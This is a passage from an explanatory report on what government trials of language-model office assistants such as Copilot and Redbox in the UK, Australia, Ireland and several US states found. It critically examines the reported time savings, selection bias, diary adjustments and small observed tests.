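# What government trials of language models in civil service work have found

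## What have governments tried, and what counts as a finding?

Since 2023, governments have tested language models on everyday civil service work, including reading documents, drafting letters and briefings, taking minutes, and answering questions from the public. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to requests. For *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), the OECD surveyed 36 of its member countries, most of them rich, and found that 64% used generative AI, the category of software that includes language models, for at least one purpose in government. The most common use was helping officials draft and search.

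Many officials had started using AI without waiting for their employers to adopt it. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026), in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in March 2025. In the seven EU countries they covered, 65% of respondents used generative AI at work, while 19% said their organisation had adopted AI.

### One briefing, twenty documents

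An official might have to condense twenty documents (old correspondence, consultation responses, minutes, and one or two research reports) into two pages for a minister who is meeting a trade association the next day.

She could give the documents to a language model and ask for a summary. Developers train such models to predict the next word in large amounts of text, as the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explains in *Redbox*, its public record of an assistant the government built for its staff. The model writes the briefing in the same way, repeatedly adding a piece of text that is likely to follow the request, the documents and what it has written so far, without checking whether it is true.

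The first obstacle is length, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Engineers measure this limit in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Of the models that Redbox offered in early 2025, GPT-4o accepted 128,000 tokens, Claude 3 200,000 and Gemini 2 a million. If each of the twenty documents runs to 6,000 words, they total 160,000 tokens, which is too much for GPT-4o. Redbox also converts every file to plain text, which removes pictures and may also remove headings, tables and footnotes.

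Retrieval-augmented generation gets round the length limit by first searching a chosen set of documents for passages that match the request. The model then answers from those passages. Microsoft 365 Copilot works this way, according to the UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Copilot is the most frequently tested office assistant, meaning a language model offered to staff inside or beside their email, document and meeting software. The official may not have to gather the twenty documents, because Copilot searches whatever files she has permission to open. The Government Digital Service flagged the risk that these can include files she should never have had permission to open.

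With retrieval, the model never receives text that the search misses. If the association's sharpest complaint is in document fourteen, in wording that the search fails to match, the briefing will omit it and still read well.

A hallucination is false content that a model presents as fact. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in the *Executive summary* of its Copilot evaluation, says models sometimes return plausible but inaccurate information because they learn in training to predict patterns rather than to understand facts. In the briefing, a hallucination might be a membership figure that appears in none of the twenty documents, or a quotation from a letter that doesn't exist. Retrieval should make hallucinations rarer because it gives the model the relevant passages, but the model can still misstate a passage or merge two.

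Leaving out the complaint in document fourteen is a different kind of fault from inventing a figure, and harder to catch. An official who checks every sentence of the briefing against its source will find the invented figure but not the omission. A briefing can leave something out even when every sentence in it is true. Redbox displays a reminder under each reply that models make mistakes, and leaves the checking to the user.

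### Four kinds of deployment

General office assistants account for most of the published trials, partly because they are easy to switch on. The Australian government picked Copilot because it already had a contract with Microsoft and staff knew the programs Copilot works in. In the UK, the Department for Business and Trade evaluated Copilot in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), and the Department for Work and Pensions did so in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The Australian Treasury published *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury*. That trial had 218 users, according to the magazine Information Age. Redbox is also a general office assistant, but civil servants built it themselves.

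Other tools each do a single document task. A South Korean system drafts requests for proposals and checks them against procurement rules. The UK's Parlex searches and analyses what members of parliament have said on a subject. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland that used two small web applications built on GPT-4o. One answered questions about insurers' annual reports, and the other analysed an insurance dataset.

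Chatbots for the public include Iceland's Askur, New York City's chatbot and the UK's GOV.UK Chat. The people who use them are usually the least able to check the answers. An official reading a model-written briefing can at least compare it with the source documents.

The remaining kind is model output that informs decisions about people or money, whichever software produces it. Fifteen of the 36 countries in the OECD survey generate automated reports or summaries to inform decisions. Redbox has no formal place in any decision process, but the 7,000 documents it processed in February 2025 included grant evaluations. If an official reads summaries of twenty grant evaluations instead of the evaluations themselves and then advises on who gets the money, the model has become part of the decision, however the tool is officially described.

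The table lists the main trials in which governments gave a tool to their own staff.

| Run or reported by | Country | Dates | Scale | Kind of tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Agency | Australia | January to June 2024 | 5,765 licences | Office assistant (Copilot) |
| Australian Treasury | Australia | May to August 2024 | 218 users | Office assistant (Copilot) |
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Ireland | Registered April 2024, published 2025 | 143 participants, with and without the tool | Two single-task tools |
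| Government Digital Service | UK | September to December 2024 | 20,000 licences | Office assistant (Copilot) |
| Department for Business and Trade | UK | October to December 2024 | 1,000 licences | Office assistant (Copilot) |
| Department for Work and Pensions | UK | October 2024 to March 2025 | 3,549 licences | Office assistant (Copilot) |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | UK | Pilot under way in February 2025 | 2,000 users | Office assistant (Redbox) |

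The rows overlap, so adding them up would overstate how much testing there has been. Both UK departments were among the twelve organisations in the cross-government experiment, and the Treasury trial was part of the Australian one. People in the same trial may also have tested different versions of a product. Microsoft released 60 updates to Copilot after the Australian trial began, and agencies installed them at different times or not at all.

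### What staff report

Satisfaction surveys are the weakest evidence. They can show whether people use a tool, what they use it for and whether they want to keep it, which helps in deciding whether to renew the licences, but they can't show that any work got faster or better. The results also depend on who answers. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and warn that its members may be more engaged with technology than other public servants.

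Self-reported time savings are estimates, although giving them in minutes makes them look more solid. The Government Digital Service asked Copilot users to estimate their average daily saving by choosing a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" up to "more than an hour". Analysts gave each person the middle of the band and counted the top band as 60 minutes. To answer, our official has to compare her day with an imagined one in which she wrote the briefing unaided. She may also want to keep her licence, which the Department for Work and Pensions acknowledged could affect replies. The Government Digital Service experiment had no comparison group of staff without the tool, although a minister told the UK Parliament in the written statement *AI in Government* (2025) that it had used "a robust methodology".

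Such estimates are probably better for ranking tasks than for counting minutes. If people exaggerate by about the same proportion on every task, the ranking is still correct even though the total is too high.

The Department for Business and Trade made self-reports more informative by asking about single tasks. For one week in November 2024, licence holders logged each use of Copilot in a diary, recording how long the task took and estimating how long it would have taken without Copilot. If they discarded the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, analysts counted the time as a loss. An official who spent ten minutes producing a draft briefing and then deleted it would therefore be counted as losing ten minutes, which a general question about average savings might miss. The calculated savings on other tasks still depended on participants' guesses about how long the work would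 have taken without Copilot.

A comparison group removes some of the guesswork from a survey. The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without licences, sampled to match the users on business area and grade. It compared the time the two groups reported spending on eight routine tasks. Its analysts used regression, a statistical method, to adjust for recorded differences between the groups, including age, job type and interest in AI. They couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences, such as motivation. The department also had no measurements from before the trial, so it recorded users' interest in AI only after they had spent months with Copilot.

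### How keen volunteers inflate a result

Selection bias occurs when the people who get a tool, or who answer questions about it, differ from everyone else in ways that affect the result. It can double an apparent benefit even if everyone tells the truth.

Suppose a department has 1,000 people, 200 of them keen on AI. An AI office assistant would save each of those 200 people 40 minutes a day, because they experiment with it and their work suits it, but would save the other 800 only 15 minutes each. The average saving would be (200 × 40 + 800 × 15) ÷ 1,000, or 20 minutes. If the department offers 200 licences to volunteers and the keen people take them all, they will accurately report in a survey that they save 40 minutes a day. A finance director who multiplies 40 minutes by 1,000 staff will then budget for twice the actual saving.

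Even with a comparison group, a trial can overstate the time a tool saves if its users volunteered, because volunteers may already have been quicker than their colleagues. If volunteers take 60 minutes to write a briefing without the tool and 40 with it, while colleagues without the tool take 80, the comparison shows a saving of 40 minutes when the tool saved only 20.

Australia's Copilot trial was open to selection bias because staff volunteered or were picked by their agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix B* reports that 73% of those who answered the first survey were already optimistic about Copilot. The agency's *Methodological limitations* shows that IT staff made up 5% of the public service but 22% of respondents to the final survey, while service delivery staff, who deal with the public, made up about 25% of the workforce but 4% of respondents. The agency reports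 a margin of error of 5% for its surveys, but that covers only chance variation in sampling, not bias in who took part or responded.

The Department for Business and Trade tried to limit volunteer bias by giving about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff. But volunteers supplied 82% of the 300 diaries it analysed, which means roughly one in three volunteers returned a diary, compared with fewer than one in five of the randomly chosen staff. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups, which is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison leaves out people who never replied.

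Selection can also hide a benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions suggested that people who enjoy new technology may spend longer than others on searches and emails even without the tool, so a raw comparison would make the tool look less useful than it is.

### Watching the work

An observed task doesn't rely on recall, because someone sets an exercise, times it and has the result marked. The Department for Business and Trade gave six Copilot users and five colleagues without it short exercises in summarising, drafting, data analysis and making slides. Participants shared their screens and thought aloud while a facilitator timed them, and a second analyst marked the work for quality and accuracy without knowing who had used Copilot. This method can reveal things that users would never report, such as errors they didn't notice. But eleven people is a very small sample. In a group of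 five, one person who takes 20 minutes longer than she otherwise would raises the group's average by four minutes. The department also didn't assign people to the two groups at random, but drew the comparison group from colleagues the users had suggested.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so the two groups otherwise differ only by luck, and researchers can estimate how much of the gap in their results luck could explain. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2024), a trial at the Central Bank of Ireland, participants chose a document task or a data task and first took a test without AI, which gave a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a group with the tool or a group without it. Markers scored the answers without knowing which group had written them. The researchers had also entered the trial in a public registry in April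 2024. Registering a plan in advance makes it harder for researchers to pick the most flattering measure after seeing the results.

Even so, the trial's evidence on quality was stronger than its evidence on speed, because participants recorded their own times. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable with each other, but it doesn't make them typical of the bank. Some 208 staff registered an interest, and the 143 who took part were about 7% of the workforce. A task with a 60-minute limit also can't show what happens after a year, when people have learned the tool's weaknesses or stopped looking for them.

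In *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, Leigh and Wong (2024) registered a smaller Australian trial that would compare each person's work with and without AI. Ten to twenty public servants would each do four policy tasks of up to 30 minutes, two with AI and two without, assigned at random. This design controls for differences between people, but with so few participants, only a large effect would be detectable. The registry entry lists no results.

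Measured service outcomes would matter most to a minister or a taxpayer, such as how long people wait for a decision, how many decisions are wrong and what each one costs. Saving an official half an hour on a briefing has little value if the official uses that time to write an unnecessary second draft. Outcomes need a comparison just as time savings do, because waiting times also fall when a department hires staff or gets fewer applications. Ideally, a government would randomly choose which offices get the tool first, then use their ordinary records to compare outcomes with those of the offices still waiting. Few governments are close to doing this. Ten of the 36 countries in the OECD survey reported measuring the impact of any of their AI uses. The OECD's *Generative AI experimentation in government*, which reviewed official guidelines from 14 countries, found monitoring and evaluation to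 be a critical weakness.

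## How much time do civil servants say an office assistant saves?

UK civil servants who tried Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2024 estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. Australian public servants reported saving about an hour on certain tasks. Programmers in the UK government reported saving 56 minutes a day, and state employees in Pennsylvania reported 95 minutes. Different tools and jobs may explain some of the spread, but the surveys also counted different things, which probably matters more.

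### Where the 26 minutes came from

The Government Digital Service sent out its survey near the end of the trial and got 7,115 replies, from about 36% of the 20,000 licence holders. The 26 minutes is the average of the time bands respondents chose for a typical day. About 17% noticed no clear saving, while more than a third reported saving over half an hour.

Capping the top band at 60 minutes lowers the average slightly, but non-response probably raises it by more. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas Microsoft's usage dashboard showed that roughly 20% of licence holders went 30 days without using it. If those inactive licence holders saved no time and everyone else saved as much as the respondents, the average across all licence holders would be about 21 minutes. If nobody who skipped the survey saved any time, it would be 9 minutes. The second figure is too low, because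 thousands of the people who skipped the survey were active users, but the true average depends heavily on how much time non-respondents saved.

The Government Digital Service then converted 26 minutes a day into 13 days a year. The arithmetic works if a year has about 225 working days of seven and a half hours each, since 26 × 225 is 5,850 minutes, which is 97.5 hours, or 13 working days. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Copilot AI saves civil service hours of admin work* reported the government's figure as "nearly two weeks", which understates it, because 13 working days is more than two and a half working weeks.

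A bigger weakness of the annual figure is that the trial lasted only three months. Some staff got their licences at the end of the first month, and Christmas disrupted the last, as the Government Digital Service acknowledged. The 13 days are therefore a full-year projection from staff's impressions of a few weeks' use. The Government Digital Service also advised readers to weigh self-reported savings against other research. A minister left out that caution when telling the UK Parliament that people were "saving an average of 26 minutes per day".

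### Why "an hour a day" overstates the Australian result

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) covers a trial that distributed 5,765 licences across 56 agencies. Evaluators surveyed staff before they started (1,556 replies), partway through (1,159) and at the end (831). The time estimates come from the final survey, which about one in seven licence holders answered.

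That survey asked about each activity separately, and the Digital Transformation Agency calculated averages from time bands, much as the UK did. The average reported saving was about 1.1 hours for summarising, 1.0 for first drafts, 0.9 for meeting minutes and 0.8 for searching for information. Attending meetings had the lowest average, at just under 0.4 hours.

InnovationAus' *APS workers saved an hour a day during Copilot trial* reported that "some" Australian Public Service (APS) staff saved "up to" an hour, but its headline left out both qualifiers. The Digital Transformation Agency's own wording made the saving easy to misread. Its executive summary described saving an hour "when completing one of these 3 activities", but elsewhere the agency wrote of an hour a day for the same tasks. An hour saved per task can be much less than an hour a day. An official who summarises a long document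 twice a week, and saves an hour each time, saves an average of 24 minutes a day over a five-day week.

The agency warned that its figures were probably an upper bound, because they assume staff do each task every day. The averages for the nine activities in the survey add up to more than six hours a day, which is implausible because it would mean Copilot did most of the Australian government's office work in early 2024. The UK figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. Users there reported saving 24 minutes on drafting documents, 19 on presentations and 9 on communication tasks such as scheduling. These add up to 52 minutes, twice the saving they reported for the day as a whole.

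Some Australian civil servants said Copilot added time to their work, partly because they had to check its output. The share was 7% for making slides, 6% for data analysis, and 3% for summarising, drafting or searching. These percentages are per activity, so the share who lost time on at least one activity could be higher than 7%.

### Staff used it less than they expected

The time an assistant saves depends partly on how often people use it. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Employee-related outcomes*, 32% of respondents said they used Copilot at least a few times a day, 46% a few times a week and 21% a few times a month. Some of the occasional users said their first attempt had gone badly, or that checking and editing the output took longer than doing the work themselves. Others forgot it was there. UK respondents reported heavier use, with 39% opening Copilot several times a day.

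Expectations had been high, partly because of the marketing. Among Australians who answered both the first and last surveys, belief that Copilot would let them attend fewer meetings fell by 54%, and belief that it would cut time on email fell by 32%. iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* reported this disappointment when most of the good news was about satisfaction. Yet 86% of respondents wanted to keep the tool. Users could be disappointed and still want Copilot, because a licence costs them nothing and even one good meeting summary a month is a reason to keep it.

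Disappointment was greater at the Australian Treasury, where 218 volunteers had access to Copilot for 14 weeks. The department's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) compares the answers of 100 people before and after the trial. Beforehand, 85% expected to complete tasks faster. Afterwards, 49% said they did and 22% disagreed. The share with a negative view of using Copilot at the Treasury rose from zero to 21%.

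Only 22% of respondents to the Treasury's final survey had used Copilot four or more times a week, and 59% of the matched group said it had helped with a quarter of their workload or less. In short surveys during the trial, the share using it less than once a week or never rose from 24% to 40%. Few people answered those surveys, so the trend is rough. The evaluators suspected that people who had stopped using Copilot were also ignoring the surveys, which would mean the results overstate use.

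Some of the problems were specific to the Treasury. Many volunteers had used ChatGPT or similar products at home and found Copilot worse, partly because the Treasury's security settings limited Copilot's internet access. Copilot was also poor at handling PDFs and work that spanned several programs, which is much of what Treasury officials do.

The Treasury collected examples of Copilot saving time but didn't measure how many minutes it saved. One official said that comparing three suppliers' quotes took less than an hour with Copilot, including checking, instead of six or seven hours. Such examples may be true, but they are weak evidence of the time saved in an average week, because people submit their best ones and few officials compare quotes every day. Of the 49 managers who replied, 59% saw no effect on their team's efficiency and 80% saw no effect on whether work arrived on time.

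### Why coders and Pennsylvanians reported more

The UK's larger figure comes from coding assistants, which suggest and write program code. The Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) describes a trial that ran from November 2024 to February 2025 with 2,500 licences on offer. Staff took up only about half of them, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*. Users reported saving 56 minutes a working day. The 28 days in the department's title come from the same conversion as for Copilot, which assumes 225 working days a year of seven and a half hours each.

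The 56 minutes seem to be a total across tasks, whereas the Copilot figure came from a single question about the day as a whole. Markson (2025), in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, reported that writing code and analysis accounted for 24 of the minutes. The evaluators conceded that optimism and overlap between the answers for different tasks might have inflated the total. Coders used only 15% of the generated code without editing it, so a fair estimate has to subtract a good deal of time spent checking and fixing.

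The coders' reported saving of 56 minutes a day also looks doubtful because only 39% of them thought their productivity would fall if they lost the tool, compared with 63% of Copilot users, who had reported less than half the saving. People who saved nearly an hour a day would presumably be more likely to expect a drop.

The largest estimate, 95 minutes a day, comes from the smallest of these trials. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the state gave 175 volunteers a business version of ChatGPT between March 2024 and March 2025, and 136 of them gave feedback. In the exit survey, they estimated that they used it for 35 minutes a day and saved 95. If the 95 minutes is a net saving, 35 minutes with ChatGPT replaced 130 minutes of ordinary work, which would make people almost four times as fast. If some respondents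 forgot to subtract the 35 minutes they spent using it, the net saving is closer to 60 minutes.

It is also unclear which days the participants had in mind. Almost half were what the state called sporadic users, who turned to ChatGPT only when a need came up, and it's hard to see how they could have saved an hour and a half every working day. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's announcement described the saving as "95 minutes per day while using ChatGPT", which sounds like it covers only the days when people used it. Someone who saves 95 minutes on each of two days a week saves an average of 38 minutes a day over a five-day week.

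| Trial | Estimated saving | What the figure appears to cover | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Copilot | 26 minutes a day | The whole working day | 7,115 of 20,000 licence holders |
| Australia, Copilot | About 0.4 to 1.1 hours | One activity at a time, as if done daily | Up to 831 of 5,765 licence holders |
| UK, coding assistants | 56 minutes a day | Several tasks added together | Users among those who took up about 1,250 licences |
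| Pennsylvania, ChatGPT | 95 minutes a day | Possibly only days of use | Volunteers, at most 175 |

Pennsylvania's report says that its participants, who tended to be 35 to 54 with postgraduate degrees, were not representative and that their experience doesn't predict what other employees would get. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania still cited the report's time-saving figure when widening staff access to AI tools. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) repeated the figure in an article that also mentioned Massachusetts' plan to offer ChatGPT to all 40,000 staff in its executive branch. A similar pilot in North Carolina suggests that such figures are rough. The NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) puts the saving there at 30 to 60 minutes or more a day, with 85% of participants reporting a positive experience, the same share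 as in Pennsylvania.

The UK's figure of 26 minutes is the most useful of these for budgeting, because it covers the whole day and comes from by far the largest group. Accounting for unused licences brings it closer to 20 minutes, before any correction for people overestimating the time they saved.

### Who gained most

Reported time savings differed fairly little between kinds of office worker. In the UK, staff from senior executive officer to Grade 6, roughly the middle and upper-middle ranks, reported saving more than 29 minutes a day. Policy teams had trouble with Copilot when their sources contained conflicting opinions, and some users limited their use because they weren't sure it was appropriate for their work.

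In Australia, IT staff reported the highest savings on six of the nine activities, but average savings on summarising were similar across all four job groups, at 0.99 to 1.08 hours. Grade made more difference, with senior executives reporting 0.86 hours and the most junior group of middle managers reporting 1.07. The agency suggested that junior staff gain more on drafting and note-taking because they do more of this work and have had less practice at it.

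Job groups gave such similar answers that correcting for the surplus of IT staff in the Australian sample would shift the averages by only a few minutes. Enthusiasm is a more serious worry, because adjusting for job would not correct for having too many keen staff within each group. Too few front-line staff answered to say much about them.

Some disabled and neurodivergent staff (people with conditions such as autism, ADHD or dyslexia) reported the most distinctive benefits. A dyslexic user told the Government Digital Service that Copilot helped them adjust the tone of their writing, and a user with dyspraxia, which affects coordination, said emails had become much easier. At the Australian Treasury, staff said they used it to start tasks they would otherwise put off because of ADHD or autism, and to follow long meetings again after losing focus. One person who needed time off for mental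 health reasons said it helped them catch up faster afterwards and eased the stigma they felt about being away. Part-time staff also used meeting summaries to catch up on what they had missed.

Most of the evidence that Copilot improves accessibility consists of comments from people who chose to speak. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Unintended outcomes* relies on focus groups and a few remarks, including one from a user who found it easier to rewrite documents in plain English. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade gives these comments some support, since it also found Copilot particularly beneficial for neurodiverse colleagues. Minutes saved are probably the wrong measure of this benefit, because if someone can now send an email without first asking a colleague to check it, time is only part of what they gain.

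Not every disabled user benefits. Australian agencies reported problems getting Copilot to work with JAWS, a screen reader many blind people rely on, and the trial didn't set out to solve them. The Treasury's evaluators suggested that staff who face accessibility barriers could get priority for licences, which seems sensible if someone first checks that Copilot works with the software they already use.

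### What training did

In Australia, 75% of respondents who had received three or more forms of training felt confident using Copilot, compared with 47% of those who had received one. This gap isn't strong evidence for training, because the four main forms included reading about Copilot online and experimenting with it, as well as sessions run by agencies and by Microsoft. People keen enough to do three of these would probably have become confident without the classes. The figures also measure confidence rather than time saved.

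The Government Digital Service called training essential and found that people who were more familiar with AI reported larger savings. The causation could run either way, because people who get good results from a tool tend to use it more and become familiar with it. At the Treasury, the share of people who felt at least fairly competent rose from 30% to 48%, although formal training was little more than an onboarding session and a basic online course.

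Staff asked for more specific training than a tour of features. Australian participants complained that Microsoft's trainers focused on what the buttons did and sometimes couldn't answer questions about government work. Participants learned more from sessions where colleagues showed each other real uses. Pennsylvania offered weekly office hours and small-group help, but some volunteers still said they were too busy to learn.

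A Microsoft representative told the Treasury that learning to use Copilot well can take up to 12 weeks, nearly the whole length of its trial. If so, these early surveys understate how much time experienced users would save. But Microsoft has an interest in that explanation, and the Treasury's occasional users were gradually giving up on Copilot during the weeks when they should have been getting better at it. In the UK trial, use of Copilot in Word and Outlook also fell from its peak before that trial ended.

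Neither the UK nor the Australian calculation subtracts the time people spent learning to use Copilot. This hardly matters for regular users, because someone who saves 26 minutes a day would make up the time spent on a half-day course in about nine working days, but someone who opens Copilot twice a month might never make it up.

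## Do the reported savings hold up when work is compared or observed?

The reported savings mostly hold up for reading and summarising documents, but not for data analysis. In two tests of data analysis, people using a language model produced worse results than people without one and finished no sooner. Police officers in a US trial wrote reports no faster with AI than without it. This evidence comes from two randomised trials and from two UK departments that did more than ask users to estimate their savings. None of it gives a trustworthy figure for minutes saved per day, though one of the departments published a number that could be mistaken for one.

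### Nineteen minutes a day, or nineteen minutes a task?

The Department for Work and Pensions gave 3,549 Copilot licences to head-office staff, first come, first served. Some volunteered, and managers or colleagues nominated others. Jobcentre staff, who deal with claimants, got none. In the department's survey, 48% of licence holders responded, as did 27% of the colleagues it asked for comparison.

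A raw comparison of the two groups would mislead if they did different jobs. Suppose policy staff write more emails than finance staff and also got more of the licences. Copilot users might then appear to spend longer on email than non-users, even if the tool had sped up every email they wrote. A regression deals with this by estimating how much email time goes with each job, grade, age group and so on, and crediting the licence only with the gap that remains:

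time spent = a + b × licence + c × other characteristics + unexplained remainder

Here "licence" is 1 for people who had Copilot and 0 for people who didn't, so b is the estimated effect of having it. The department fitted the equations for time, job satisfaction and quality of work together, because someone who is unusually happy at work may also rate their work unusually highly. Fitting them together can make the estimates more precise, but it doesn't correct for bias in who got a licence.

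The analysts estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. They also estimated that it raised users' satisfaction with their jobs by 0.56 points and with the quality of their work by 0.49 points, both on seven-point scales.

The 19 minutes is probably the average daily saving on one task, rather than the total for the day. The department defined its measure as an average across eight tasks, and its estimates for those tasks average 19 minutes a day: 26 for searching, 25 for writing emails, 24 for summarising information, 20 for producing or editing documents, 19 for scheduling meetings, 17 for checking one's own writing, 15 for data analysis or coding, and 9 for meeting notes. If so, the total saving would be 155 minutes a day, or more than two and a half hours.

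The department's regression estimates are hard to believe because users reported much smaller savings. When the department asked users how much time Copilot saved them per day, 30% said more than an hour, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes and 27% said less than 30. If we count the top band as 60 minutes, the other two at their midpoints and everyone else as zero, the average is about 37 minutes. The department describes its regression estimates as generally more conservative than users' own reports, but by this calculation they are about four times as large.

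The most likely explanation is that licence holders had different work to begin with, in ways the controls didn't capture. At the Department for Business and Trade, people using Copilot lost more time on scheduling than on any other task. Yet licence holders at the Department for Work and Pensions reported spending 19 fewer minutes a day on scheduling than non-users. The smallest gap was for meeting notes, one of the most popular uses of Copilot. If Copilot had caused these gaps, they should be largest where it works best. Perhaps the people who got licences had fewer meetings to arrange.

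The estimate also depends heavily on whether it is adjusted for interest in AI. It was 11 minutes after adjusting for business area, grade, gender, age, job and health, and 19 when the analysts added interest in AI, where the two groups differed most. A good experience with Copilot could have changed how people remembered their earlier interest, and adjusting for answers affected in this way can bias the estimate in either direction. The department had committed to the full set of controls before it collected any data, so it didn't choose them to get the larger figure. But the published margin of error, 17 to 22 minutes, reflects only chance, and it doesn't overlap with the margin of 9 to 14 minutes without the AI questions.

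The results on satisfaction and quality are more stable, but harder to interpret. The quality estimate barely changed whatever the analysts controlled for, but it measures how pleased people were with their own work, which nobody marked. Managers putting people forward for scarce licences may well have chosen those who already liked their jobs, which would inflate the job satisfaction estimate. The department has no earlier survey to check this against. Controls reduced the satisfaction estimate from 0.70 to 0.56, and better controls might have reduced it further.

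### How two hours became 36 minutes

The Department for Business and Trade had 300 usable diaries, in which people logged 1,424 uses of Copilot over about a week. When someone hadn't used the output, or had done the task only because Copilot was available, analysts replaced the claimed saving with a loss equal to the time spent. They also removed entries that looked like mistakes, such as minutes typed into a box meant for hours.

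Suppose an official uses Copilot for three pieces of data analysis in a week:

- She had to do the first one anyway. It takes an hour instead of three, so she saves two hours.
- The second takes half an hour, and she thinks it would have taken two hours by hand. The result is no good and she discards it. The claimed saving of an hour and a half becomes a loss of half an hour.
- The third takes an hour and would have taken four by hand, but without Copilot she would never have bothered. The claimed saving of three hours becomes a loss of one.

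Before the adjustment, her average saving is nearly 2.2 hours per task. Afterwards it is 10 minutes.

The department's real figures moved in much the same way. The table gives the average hours saved per task, with losses as negative numbers.

| Task | Claimed saving | Unused outputs counted as losses | Extra tasks also counted as losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
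| Research summaries | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Meeting notes | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slides | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Image generation | 1.5 | 0.3 | -0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0.0 | -0.5 | -0.6 |

Brainstorming and data analysis had the largest claimed savings. After the adjustment, drafting saved much more time than any other task, because people mostly used Copilot to draft things they had to write anyway, and they kept what it produced. The saving for data analysis fell from 2.0 hours to 0.6, mostly because people were running analyses they would otherwise have skipped. Images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour, mostly because people threw them away. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025), a post on the department's blog, lists images,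 scheduling and slides as the tasks on which Copilot saved no time.

The adjustment is right for estimating how much time Copilot frees up, but it understates Copilot's value because it treats every extra task as worthless. An analysis that someone would otherwise have skipped may improve a decision or may add nothing useful, and there is no way to tell which from the diaries.

Some of the averages also come from very few cases. The diaries contained 47 usable timings for data analysis, 22 for images and 14 for scheduling, so a few unusual entries could change those averages substantially. The averages for meeting notes (233 timings) and emails (165) are more reliable.

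### From savings per task to savings per day

The Department for Business and Trade reported savings per task, not per day. The 26 minutes a day that some reports credit to it is the cross-government figure.

Microsoft's usage data allows a rough estimate of the daily saving. Licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions each over the pilot's 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. The average saving was about 26 minutes per task, when the adjusted saving for each type of task is weighted by how often it appeared in the diaries. If every action were a complete task, the average licence holder would have saved 1.14 × 26, or about 30 minutes a day.

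An action is probably less than a complete task, because people often need several attempts to get a usable draft. If each task takes two actions, the saving drops to 15 minutes a day, and if it takes three, to 10. The people who returned diaries logged about 0.95 tasks per working day. At two actions per task, they would have taken 1.9 actions a day, well above the average of 1.14, as you would expect if keener users were more likely to return a diary.

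This rough calculation shows that half an hour a day is near the top of the plausible range for this department, but not where in that range the true saving lies. The usage data counts part-time staff and people on leave as if they worked every day, which lowers the average number of actions, while optimistic guesses in the diaries raise the average reported saving.

In the usage data, only about 30% of licence holders used Copilot on an average working day. For all licence holders to save an average of 30 minutes a day, those who used it would have had to save about 100 minutes each.

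### Eleven people under observation

The department also watched 11 people work, each for up to an hour, to see whether the diaries were believable. Six analysed a fictional dataset in Excel and presented the results on a slide, three with Copilot and three without. The other five compared two reports in a written summary and then wrote a short email about it, three with Copilot and two without. Marks for accuracy and quality run from 1 (poor) to 5 (perfect).

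| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| Excel analysis | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| Slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |

Copilot's best result in any of the UK trials was for summarising. Users took less than a third as long as participants without it and made fewer mistakes. But the 41-minute average for those without Copilot comes from only two people. If one took 55 minutes and the other 28, Copilot's advantage over the faster person would be much smaller. Perhaps, too, the participants without Copilot read both reports properly, which some people may want civil servants to do.

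The slide results show that speed alone is a poor measure. Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner, but scored 1.5 for accuracy against a perfect 5. These scores are a little uncertain because three whole-number marks can't average 1.5, so the marker either gave half points or scored only two of the three pieces of work.

The observed sessions matched the diaries on two of the four tasks, summaries and emails. Diary keepers reported saving time on data analysis, but observed users were slower. The diaries showed no saving on slides, but observed users were faster. The department concluded that the sessions and diaries showed similar trends, and that bias had therefore had little effect on the reported savings, but two matches out of four, from 11 people, can't rule out bias in the diaries. Elsewhere its report says, more accurately, that the observed results need caution and should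 only supplement the other evidence.

### When chance decides who gets the tool

Few randomised trials of language models among public employees have been published. One, at the Central Bank of Ireland, tested two of the same kinds of work with 143 people instead of 11, and its results were in the same direction.

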